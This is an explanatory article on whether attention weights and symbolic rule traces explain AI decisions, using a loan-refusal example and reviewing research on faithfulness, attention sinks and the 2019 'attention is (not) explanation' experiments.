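# Attention and Symbolic Reasoning as Routes to Interpretable AI Decisions

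## What an interpretable decision is, and the two proposed routes to one

Interpretability, in artificial intelligence, is the degree to which people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. Early AI programs mostly followed rules that a person could read. Neural networks, which now dominate the field, learn from examples and store what they learn in millions or even trillions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Two features of AI design are still reputed to make decisions understandable. The first is attention, the central mechanism in the networks behind current language models, which produces weights that seem to show which parts of an input mattered. The second is a symbolic component (rules, logic or programs) joined to a network, which works in steps that people can follow. How much either feature explains depends partly on what counts as an explanation, and researchers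 don't agree on that. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used "interpretability" for several distinct ideas and that the term had no formal technical meaning.

Suppose a woman applies for a loan by filling in a form and writing a page about her finances, and the bank's software refuses her. When she asks why, the bank could send her a heatmap, which is a copy of her page with each word shaded by its weight inside the model. "Missed", "payments" and "hospital" are dark, and the other words are pale. Or the bank could send her a rule and the entries in her file that met it. Under this rule, the software refuses anyone with at least one recent delinquency (an overdue payment) and a high percentage of delinquent accounts.

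The rule comes from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which sketches a lending model as a set of such conditions joined by "or". The model also refuses people who have at least four bad accounts, and people with a short credit history and at least one bad account. Any one condition is enough for a refusal, so the bank only needs to show the applicant the one she met, even if the model has hundreds.

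The rule is more useful to her than the heatmap because she can count her overdue accounts and tell the bank if its number is wrong. She can't tell from dark shading on "hospital" whether her illness excused the missed payments or counted against her. Lipton argues that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it makes claims that could be proven false and offers a way to change the decision if they are.

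It also matters whether the software really used the rule or the shaded words. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a dispute on this point. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form that let the customer understand which personal data went into the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because a customer could not understand it. The court thus asked for an explanation that is both true and intelligible, and an explanation can easily meet only one of these requirements.

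### Networks, rules, and systems that join them

A neural network converts its input into numbers, then multiplies, adds and transforms them through many layers to produce an output, such as the probability that the applicant will default. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that control these calculations, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies, gives several reasons why the result is hard to explain. The network's knowledge is spread across many parameters, the layers compound one another's effects, and the network may rely on correlations that predict well but mean nothing to the people concerned.

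A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens through alternating attention and feed-forward layers. A token is a unit of input, such as a word piece or an image patch. In an attention layer, each position in the sequence gathers information from other positions and gives each of them a share between 0 and 1, called the attention weight. The network computes these weights anew for every input. The feed-forward layer then transforms each position separately. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, explain why attention seemed useful for explanation: the weights form an explicit map from token to token, whereas the internal states of earlier recurrent networks were opaque. Some of the maps followed grammar, linking a verb such as "baked" to its object, "cake". The bank's heatmap would come from weights like these, but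 someone would have to choose which ones to draw, because BERT, an early transformer, has 144 attention heads (separate attention computations), each with its own map.

A symbolic system holds statements of fact ("this applicant has five delinquent accounts") and rules ("if an applicant has at least four, refuse"), and an inference procedure applies the rules to the facts until it reaches a conclusion. The record of the symbols and rules that led to the conclusion is called a rule trace. MYCIN, an early medical expert system that Stan and colleagues cite, could show its users which rules had led to a diagnosis. The weakness of such systems is that somebody has to supply the facts in the right form. A rule about delinquencies can't be applied to the sentence "I got behind with the card over the winter" until something has translated that sentence into a fact the system can use.

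Neuro-symbolic systems hand that translation to a neural network and keep explicit symbols and rules for operating on them. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the bargain in these terms: networks generalise from noisy, partial data but often lack explicit reasoning, while symbolic reasoning is sound but breaks when information is incomplete. Beyond that the label is loose. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, observe that the field has no generally accepted formal definition, and they offer one. Let φ be a logical sentence and ω an interpretation, that is, one way of assigning values such as true or false to all the symbols. A logic function l picks out the interpretations that satisfy φ. A belief function b, usually a neural network's output, gives each interpretation a weight. Inference adds up the products:

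F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω), summed over all ω.

(Their general version has an integral in place of the sum, to allow for symbols with continuous values.)

Suppose the network reads the loan applicant's page and gives a probability of 0.9 to "recent delinquency" and 0.8 to "high percentage of delinquent accounts". Each symbol can be true or false, so there are four interpretations. If the symbols are independent, the interpretation in which both are true has weight 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the other three have weights 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. The condition for refusal holds only when both are true, so the system gives it a probability of 0.72. Independence is a poor assumption here, because someone with many delinquent accounts is more likely to have a recent delinquency. De Smet and De Raedt assume independence in their own example for simplicity, but their definition does not require it.

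### Faithful and plausible explanations

The court's two demands closely resemble two properties described in the research literature. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. A bank could train a second program on letters written by loan officers and have it write a reason for every refusal. The letters would be highly plausible but would have no connection to the model that made the decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

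An explanation's usefulness is not evidence that it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that draws heatmaps over text, highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the odd ones, and their own decisions improve, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the output. Expert approval is not evidence of faithfulness either, because a person who could already tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with the correct answer also fails as a test, because if the bank's model refused the applicant for a silly reason, a faithful explanation has to give that reason.

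They do not think that any explanation will be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it will misdescribe the model somewhere, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They therefore ask for degrees of faithfulness, measured for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, applied one version of this idea. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They therefore turned each explanation into a small predictor by adding up the stated effects of the features, then measured how well it reproduced the model's predictions on data it had not seen. They also damaged explanations on purpose to see which existing quality scores would detect the damage. Scores that reward simple or sparse explanations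 rated the damaged ones higher, so simplicity is evidently little indication of how well an explanation describes the model. The method suits tables of named features such as income and debt, but it has no obvious equivalent for a heatmap over a page of prose.

### Transparent by design, or explained afterwards

Lipton divides ways of interpreting a model into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post-hoc explanation, produced after training, provides other information about the model and may not reveal how it works. He separates three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it converges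 to a unique solution.

Rules do not automatically pass these tests. Lipton points out that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that a tree may be huge while the path to any single decision stays short. Similarly, each applicant can check her own refusal under the lending model above, though perhaps nobody can grasp the whole set of conditions. Stan and colleagues add that how rules are named and grouped affects whether people understand them.

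Both attention and symbolic reasoning can be part of a model's design or used to explain it after training. Attention weights are part of the transformer's own computation, and some researchers have called them inherently interpretable. Kadem and Zheng nonetheless class the reading of attention maps as post-hoc, because it observes a trained model without testing what causes its output. On the symbolic side, 79 of the 273 studies reviewed by Stan and colleagues extract rules from a network that has already been trained, so those rules are also post-hoc explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg sensibly recommend treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same tests as any other.

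Rudin makes the best-known case for transparency by design in high-stakes decisions. She argues that if a separate explanation agreed with the black box (a model too complicated or too secret to read) in every respect, the explanation could replace it. If the explanation agrees only 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten. An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still misdescribe its computation. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions quite well even though the model does not use race. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) likewise objects that such methods approximate a system's outputs without explaining how it reasons.

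She also objects that a heatmap shows which parts of an image a network attends to, but not what it does with them. In her example, a photograph of a Siberian husky, the attention map giving the evidence for "husky" looks essentially the same as the one giving the evidence for "transverse flute". The applicant puzzling over the word "hospital" has the same difficulty.

Rudin calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable, at least for structured data with meaningful features. This trade-off is the usual defence of black boxes. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, takes more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The organisers of a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it.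 Interpretable models performed just as well, and one by a team that included Rudin won a prize. She suspects that interpretable models can match black boxes because finite data usually allow many models of about equal accuracy, and a set that large often includes a readable one.

This evidence applies better to the loan form than to the applicant's page of prose. Rudin grants that deep learning has major advantages on images, where the raw inputs are pixels with no meaning of their own, and she proposes building readable parts into the network, which takes more effort and expertise. Free text is similarly hard to interpret from its raw inputs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends interpretable models for regulators, auditors and affected people, but adds that the claim of equal accuracy "must be tested, not assumed". Lipton, by contrast, worries that a hospital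 might give up predictive power, and so the health of some patients, to make its doctors comfortable. The disagreement is largely about fact. Rudin also proposes that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would help to settle the disagreement case by case.

### The case for hybrids, and what to ask of either route

Since much of the world's data is text and images, many researchers would rather combine neural networks with symbols than do without networks. In *In Transformer We Trust?*, a wide review of transformers in science and safety-critical work, Mondal and Jagtap (2026) expect true interpretability to come "not only from improved post-hoc analysis, but from hybrid architectures" that build reasoning and transparency into the design. They argue that explicit rules make a model's behaviour easier to check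 and tie its outputs to knowledge that people can verify. They also credit attention with partial transparency, and praise an earthquake-detection model whose attention weights peak exactly where the seismic waves arrive. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, though, this match with what seismologists expect is evidence of plausibility and doesn't show whether the model depends on those peaks.

Mondal and Jagtap's best example of a hybrid is theorem proving, where a transformer proposes steps and a symbolic engine checks that each one follows from the steps before it, so the system cannot accept an incorrect proof. They take this as a lesson for safety-critical AI in general, but it applies only where a checker exists. A lender, for example, has no engine that can confirm on the day of application that a borrower would default.

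An attention heatmap and a rule trace each explain only part of the computation. The heatmap shows how some layers moved information between tokens, but not what the feed-forward layers did with it. The rule trace shows exactly how 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, but it does not show where the 0.9 came from. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) regard neuro-symbolic models as typically interpretable by design when the symbolic reasoning is of bounded complexity and the network's symbols mean what people take them to mean. They add that even then, the trace is faithful to the explicit symbolic computation but does not by itself explain how the network produced its symbols.

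Jacovi and Goldberg describe a rough test for whether a heatmap is wrong, which is to erase the words it marks as most important and run the model again. If the bank's model still refuses the applicant with nearly the same score, the map is probably wrong about what mattered. To test the rule, one can correct a fact and see whether the decision changes as it should. But the rule would pass that test even if the network had mistaken a payment reminder for a missed payment, and somebody would have to open the file to find that mistake.

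## How attention selects information

Attention began as a fix for a problem in machine translation. In the neural translation systems of the early 2010s, one recurrent network (a network that reads a sequence step by step) compressed the source sentence into a single vector, and a second network wrote the translation from it. The vector had the same length however long the sentence was, and these systems translated long sentences poorly. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept one vector for each source word. Before writing each new word, their system scored all of these vectors, converted the scores into weights that add up to one, and used the weighted average of the vectors to predict the word. It scored 26.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of agreement with human translations, compared with 17.82 for the older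 design, and its translation quality did not drop on sentences of 50 words or more.

The weights were a by-product, but they seemed to explain the system's output. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", a plot of the weights showed it matching "zone" with "Area" and then working backwards through the other two words. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight reflects the "importance" of a source position for the next word. They also complicated this reading by noting that each vector contains information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around its own position. A large weight on "Area" therefore shows that the system drew on the vector stored there, which probably also contained information about "Economic".

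In *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), Xu, Ba and colleagues applied attention to image captioning and presented it as a way to visualise what the model "sees". They used the attention maps to explain the model's mistakes, such as captions that named objects missing from the picture. One version of the model picked a single location for each word, and each location's weight was the probability that it was the right place to focus. The other version blended all the locations, and each weight was a location's relative importance in the blend. In training the second version, they added a penalty that pushed it to give every part of the image about equal attention over the course of a caption. The penalty improved the captions, but it also means that the maps partly reflect the pressure to cover the whole image.

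*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which removed the recurrent network and used attention alone to relate words to one another. The paper mentioned interpretability only as a "side benefit", saying that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and that many heads seemed to follow grammar or meaning in the examples inspected. Later surveys went further. In *Attention, Please!*, Correia and Colombini (2021) compared attention in networks to human attention and wrote that it filters out irrelevant stimuli. In *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) called each weight "a direct indication" of how important an item is relative to the others. Mondal and Jagtap describe this as an "intuitive assumption" that made attention maps a standard way of explaining models.

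### One head, step by step

Suppose the loan applicant's page begins "Missed payments", and the model puts a special marker before it, as many language models do with every input. Each of these three tokens has a vector. An attention head multiplies each vector by three matrices learned in training to produce a query, a key and a value. The head uses the queries and keys to compute the attention weights, and it passes on the values.

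To update the position of "payments", the head takes the query there and compares it with the key at each position. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. (Models that write from left to right block all later positions, so "payments" can draw only on itself and the two tokens before it.) For all positions at once, the whole calculation is

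Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. The division by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so longer vectors give larger scores. Very large scores would push the softmax into a region where training barely changes anything. Their heads used d = 64, so they divided by 8.

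If the dot products for the three tokens are 16, 6 and 0.4, dividing by 8 gives scores of 2, 0.75 and 0.05. The softmax raises the number e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.12 and 1.05, and divides each result by their total. The weights are therefore about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Finally, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the three results together. Suppose the value vectors have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 1:

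| Token | Score | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 2 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "Missed" | 0.75 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 |
| "payments" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

In this head, the token with the most attention contributes least. This can happen because the head computes the weights from queries and keys alone, while a separate matrix produces the values. A heatmap of this head would show a dark start marker and a pale "Missed", although most of what the head passed on came from "Missed". Some researchers correct for this by measuring the length of the weighted value vector. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports that this reduces the apparent attention to special markers. The length is still only a partial guide, because contributions that point in opposite directions can cancel and later layers may not use the result.

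A weight is also a share, so it depends on the other tokens' scores. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 lowers the weight on "Missed" from 0.20 to 0.12, even though the score and value of "Missed" stay the same. The same word can therefore look paler in a longer text because other words matched the query too.

### Many heads and many layers

A single weighted average blurs together the information it combines. Vaswani and colleagues reduced this problem by running eight attention heads in parallel, each with its own three matrices and its own attention weights. They joined the eight outputs end to end and multiplied the result by another matrix to get one vector per position. Their model had stacks of six layers. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers of 128 heads, so it produces 16,128 attention maps for a single prompt, compared with BERT's 144.

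Layers do not replace a position's vector. Each one adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, writes the update as

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + attention output + feed-forward output

where x(ℓ) is the vector that enters layer ℓ. In the 2017 transformer, the feed-forward layer expanded each vector from 512 entries to 2,048, set the negative ones to zero, and compressed the result back to 512. No attention weight records this step. A head might bring "Missed" to the position of "payments", for example, and the feed-forward layer might turn the pair into something like "delinquent borrower".

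After one layer, then, the vector at "payments" already contains some information from "Missed". By layer 20 it may contain traces of much of the preceding text, along with the results of the feed-forward layers' processing. A head in layer 21 that gives this position a weight of 0.7 draws on the whole mixture, but a heatmap highlights only the word "payments". Mondal and Jagtap call this the entanglement problem. They describe work by Voita and colleagues on how much of a token's identity survives from layer to layer. In models trained to fill in missing words, as BERT was, the early layers gather context and temporarily lose information about which token stood at each position, and the last layers recover it. In models trained to predict the next word, information about past tokens fades across the layers as the prediction forms. In both cases, the heatmap's word labels are least reliable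 in the layers where most of the processing happens.

### Attention sinks

The heavy weight on the start marker in the table is typical of real models. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, define an attention sink as a token that takes a disproportionate share of attention while carrying little information. They report that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads. Other studies measured how large that weight is:

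- Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads in Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. The share was 46 per cent in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73 per cent in the one with 70 billion, and 78 per cent in the one with 405 billion.
- Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that the first token took 46.7 per cent of attention averaged over all layers of their model, and 83 per cent in one layer.

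Earlier models show the same pattern. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) analysed BERT on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Heads in early layers favoured the marker that opens the input, those in middle layers the marker that separates passages, and those in deep layers full stops and commas. These tokens often received more than half of a head's attention. Su and colleagues describe the same behaviour in image transformers, where the sinks are patches of plain background with small value vectors. A raw attention heatmap of a photograph can therefore be brightest over plain background.

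The sink depends much more on position than on meaning. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every token in the vocabularies of seven models at the start of the input. More than 98 per cent of the tokens developed extreme values in a few entries of their vectors, which they rarely did elsewhere in a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it whatever follows. This turns its vector towards a direction that one or two early feed-forward layers greatly amplify. Before the next attention layer, the model rescales each vector to a standard size, which shrinks everything except the extreme entries. The first token therefore has almost the same vector, and so almost the same key, in every prompt. Many heads learn queries that match this key. Full stops and line breaks can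 become sinks in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

That account explains how a sink forms, but not why training favours it. The usual explanation is that the softmax forces the weights to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to add at some position must still distribute all of its attention. It can do so harmlessly by putting nearly all of it on a token with a tiny value vector. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B model that behaves like this. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, whose value vector is the shortest of those they plotted, so the head changes almost nothing.

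*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proved that a softmax model sometimes has to form an attention sink, placing nearly all its attention weight on the start marker. In the task studied, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears, and zero at every other position. If a one-layer model puts some weight on ordinary tokens where there is no trigger, it has to shrink their values to almost nothing to output zero, but then it cannot report their average when the trigger comes. The error can vanish only if the model places nearly all the weight on the start marker at positions without a trigger. In models with several layers, at least one layer must do this at some position. The proof covers an artificial task and networks made only of attention layers, so it doesn't establish that every sink in a commercial model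 is unavoidable. It does show that the sinks in this task result from the rule that attention weights sum to one, because attention without that rule can solve the task with no weight on the marker. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also found in experiments that sinks did not appear in language models of up to 1 billion parameters that used a form of attention without this rule.

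Barbero and colleagues propose a broader purpose for sinks. Repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions increasingly alike, and sinks slow this down by keeping many heads nearly inactive. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the network if they had removed the start marker. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths and found essentially no sinks at 128 tokens and strong ones at longer lengths, as their theory predicts. In another experiment, they trained a model with the marker always in first place. When they removed it, the sink disappeared and the model's error measure rose from 2.69 to 7.56. This result is weaker evidence for the theory, since the model may have failed only because it was never trained without the marker.

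They also argue that sinks are necessary for learning from long texts, but the evidence is against this, at least for transformers in general. Qiu and colleagues added a gate after each head, which multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current position. The gate can bring a head's output close to zero without a sink. The first token's share of attention dropped from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the models did better on general tests and gained more than 10 points on a test of long inputs. Sun and colleagues also removed sinks, with little effect on how well their models predicted text. Transformers seem to need some way to switch a head off, and plain softmax attention does this with a sink.

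Leaving the sink out of a heatmap makes the other weights easier to see, but hides how much attention the sink received. If the bank drops the marker from the example above and rescales the other two weights, "Missed" rises from 0.20 to 0.67 and "payments" from 0.10 to 0.33, and the map no longer shows that the head gave most of its attention to the marker. *A Primer in BERTology* reports that many studies exclude special tokens in this way, and argues that doing so is unwarranted if attention to them affects the output. It is unsettled whether it does. In BERT, the separating marker receives more attention from the fifth layer onwards, while its importance for the prediction falls. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in deeper layers, removing a head did less damage the more attention that head gave to the first token. But *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work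 arguing that the sink carries structured, global information that shapes what the model writes.

Developers have begun to build the remedies into new models. According to Su and colleagues, Qwen3-Next uses gates, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS has a learned term that absorbs spare attention. These models' attention maps should be less cluttered, but they would not show whether a gate is closed. A gated head could give "hospital" a weight of 0.9 while the head's gate is near zero, and almost nothing from "hospital" would get through.

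### Routing and relevance

Attention is commonly said to focus on relevant information, which is true as a description of routing. Barbero and colleagues note that attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. The attention weights control how much of each value vector a head collects, so a position with zero weight passes nothing through that head. Because training adjusts this routing to improve the model's output, the weights are likely to have at least some connection to what matters for the task.

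The attention formula compares a query at one position with keys at others, in one layer. It has no term for the decision, so a weight does not necessarily measure a word's relevance to that decision. The match may simply link a verb to its object. A head that connects "Missed" with "payments" would produce the same attention map whether the model went on to refuse the loan or approve it.

In the translation system where attention began, the way attention routed information was a much better guide to which words were relevant. The system had a single attention step between the source sentence and each new word, and most French words have an English counterpart that a bilingual reader can identify. A loan refusal has no such counterpart in the application, so a reader who finds the heatmap convincing has nothing comparable to check it against.

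## Tests of whether attention weights explain a prediction

Unlike a loan applicant, a researcher with access to the model can check a heatmap, either by comparing the attention weights with other measures of how much each word matters or by changing the weights and seeing whether the prediction changes. Several groups ran such tests in 2019 and drew opposing conclusions. Most of them used recurrent networks with a single attention layer just before the output. These networks have one set of weights per text, so researchers don't have to choose among thousands of maps, but the models differ from transformers in ways that affect the results.

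### Consistency and exclusivity

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether the words with high attention weights are responsible for the output. If they are, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, a requirement that critics of the paper called consistency. The second requirement, exclusivity, is that a very different set of weights should give a different prediction. Otherwise, two conflicting heatmaps would explain the same output equally well.

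In their models, an encoder, usually a recurrent network that read the text in both directions, turned each word into a vector. An attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, spotting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about short texts.

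To test consistency, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and again by gradient, which measures how much the output would move if the word's input changed slightly. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the average τ for some of the tasks, with separate averages for each predicted class where there were two.

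| Task | Recurrent encoder | Encoder that does not mix words |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.44 and 0.43 | 0.67 and 0.68 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.42 and 0.40 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.07 and 0.21 | 0.79 and 0.75 |
| Questions that need two facts | −0.02 | 0.68 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.44 means the two rankings agree on 72 per cent of pairs, and 0.67 means about 84 per cent. Deleting one word at a time and measuring the change in output gave similarly weak agreement with attention. The two alternative measures agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

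The results in the right-hand column suggest that the agreement is weak because a recurrent encoder mixes the words before attention is applied. Each attention weight then belongs to a mixed vector, while the gradient traces the output back to the original words. The models in the right-hand column also use attention, but their encoder processes each word separately, so each weight applies to a single word.

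To test exclusivity, Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. This change was often tiny, even when one word had held most of the attention. They then searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights close to that maximum. In one hostile film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 (strongly negative) both times.

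Diabetes was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, shuffling the weights changed the output greatly, and it was hard to find very different weights that preserved the output. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these summaries are nearly conclusive, so the model needs to attend to them. Attention may therefore be a better guide when the evidence is concentrated in a few words. For example, it might explain a loan decision better when the application mentions bankruptcy once than when it hints at money trouble in every paragraph.

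Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and deletions do not establish an input's true importance, and that how strong the correlation should be is a matter of judgement. They also granted that the model's attention layer might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a prediction may have several good explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply focused on these last two points.

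### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the consistency experiments convincing but disputed the exclusivity experiments. They argued that a model computes attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its other layers, while the adversarial search had detached the weights and picked new ones separately for every text. Nobody had shown that any single model would produce all those misleading maps. They also objected that attention offers *an* explanation, which need not be the only one. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the model reduces them to one number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings lead to the same result.

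They proposed four tests, using the same kind of recurrent model on six of the original datasets.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests whether the model needs attention at all. It compares a model with learned attention weights to one retrained with all the weights fixed to be equal, using F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Equal weights scored 0.960 on AG News, compared with 0.964 for learned weights, and 0.934 compared with 0.942 on the baseball and hockey posts. The gap was larger for diabetes, at 0.706 compared with 0.775. The paper concludes that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and drops the two news datasets. This weakens part of the case made in "Attention is not Explanation", because shuffling the weights should change little when the model doesn't need them. It doesn't reassure someone relying on a heatmap, though, because a model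 that doesn't need attention produces heatmaps that look just as confident.

The second test measures how much attention weights vary by chance, by comparing eight models that differ only in their random starting values. The weights were surprisingly stable on short film-review sentences (the SST dataset). They varied a lot between models on discharge summaries without diabetes, which makes the extreme adversarial weights found on those summaries less impressive.

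For the third test, they gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately, and made it use them in training and testing. The idea is that weights which capture something real about the words should help another model. The fourth test supplied the adversarial weights for this comparison. Instead of searching text by text, they trained a whole model to match the original's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. Its training objective was to minimise

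change in output − λ × difference in attention,

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the attention to differ. The simple network had these F1 scores with each set of weights:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
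| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on anaemia, the ordinary weights were much better guides than the adversarial ones. The ordinary weights evidently favoured words that help to predict the answer, so they are not arbitrary. But the dispute was about whether the original model relied on those words, and a word can help to predict the answer even if this model did not use it. The adversary's poor scores are also ambiguous, because its recurrent encoder could have moved the useful information to other positions, where its own final layer could use it but a word-by-word network could not.

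The fourth test, by contrast, mostly counted against exclusivity, because attention could often change greatly with little effect on predictions. On IMDb, one trained adversary's attention diverged from the original model's by 0.405 on average, while its output differed by only 0.014 and its F1 score was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. When training pushed the attention further from the original, the divergence rose to 0.615, close to the maximum, and the F1 score was still 0.905. On SST, the attention could change almost without limit with no loss of performance. Diabetes was again harder for the adversary, whose F1 score was 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, down from the original's 0.775.

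Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that adversarial attention exists for some tasks, although they thought the text-by-text search had considerably exaggerated how easy it is to find. They agreed that its existence should concern anyone who wants one true, faithful account of how a model links its input to its output. Their defence of attention is strongest for people who need only a plausible rationale, because a second plausible rationale does not refute the first.

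### Removing weights and flattening them

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They checked only whether the weights rank the vectors by importance to the final decision, not whether the vectors still stand for particular words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and ran the last layer again. If the model's answer changed, they counted a decision flip.

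Removing the vector with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, so attention carries some information about importance. But in models that attended to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight left the decision unchanged in about 86 to 91 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset. Most of these texts had only a few sentences. Redundancy explains some of the unchanged decisions. If three sentences of a question mention football, a model can still classify the question as sports without any one of them.

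They therefore went on removing vectors, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared attention with a ranking by the gradient with respect to the attention weights. For every model whose encoder mixed words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did. This comparison is fairer to attention than a correlation, because both rankings have to produce the flip and the gradient is not assumed to be right.

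The encoder also affected these results. Models that attended to individual words through a recurrent encoder often kept the same decision until most of the words had been removed, even though most texts had dozens or hundreds of words. When each vector could draw only on its near neighbours, the decision flipped after far fewer removals. Without any encoder, it flipped after fewer still, and attention then did about as well as the gradient or better.

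Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues argued in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) that the critics had tested attention on the wrong tasks. When a model classifies a single text, the query is a vector learned in training that is the same for every input. The attention layer then works like a gate that scales each word according to that word's own vector. When the task involves two texts, such as a passage and a question, the query comes from the question and the weights depend on how the two texts relate.

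Training models with equal attention weights lowered accuracy on single texts by about one percentage point or less. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 75.7 per cent to about 34 per cent. On an English–German translation set, the BLEU score fell from 31.3 to about 21.

Vashishth and colleagues also showed people the three words with the highest weights and asked whether these were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, people judged the words relevant in 84 per cent of film reviews and 98.5 per cent of simple question-answering items. With randomly shuffled weights, the model still classified 84 per cent of the reviews correctly, but it answered only 24 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers concluded that attention reflects the model's reasoning in tasks that involve two texts, such as question answering.

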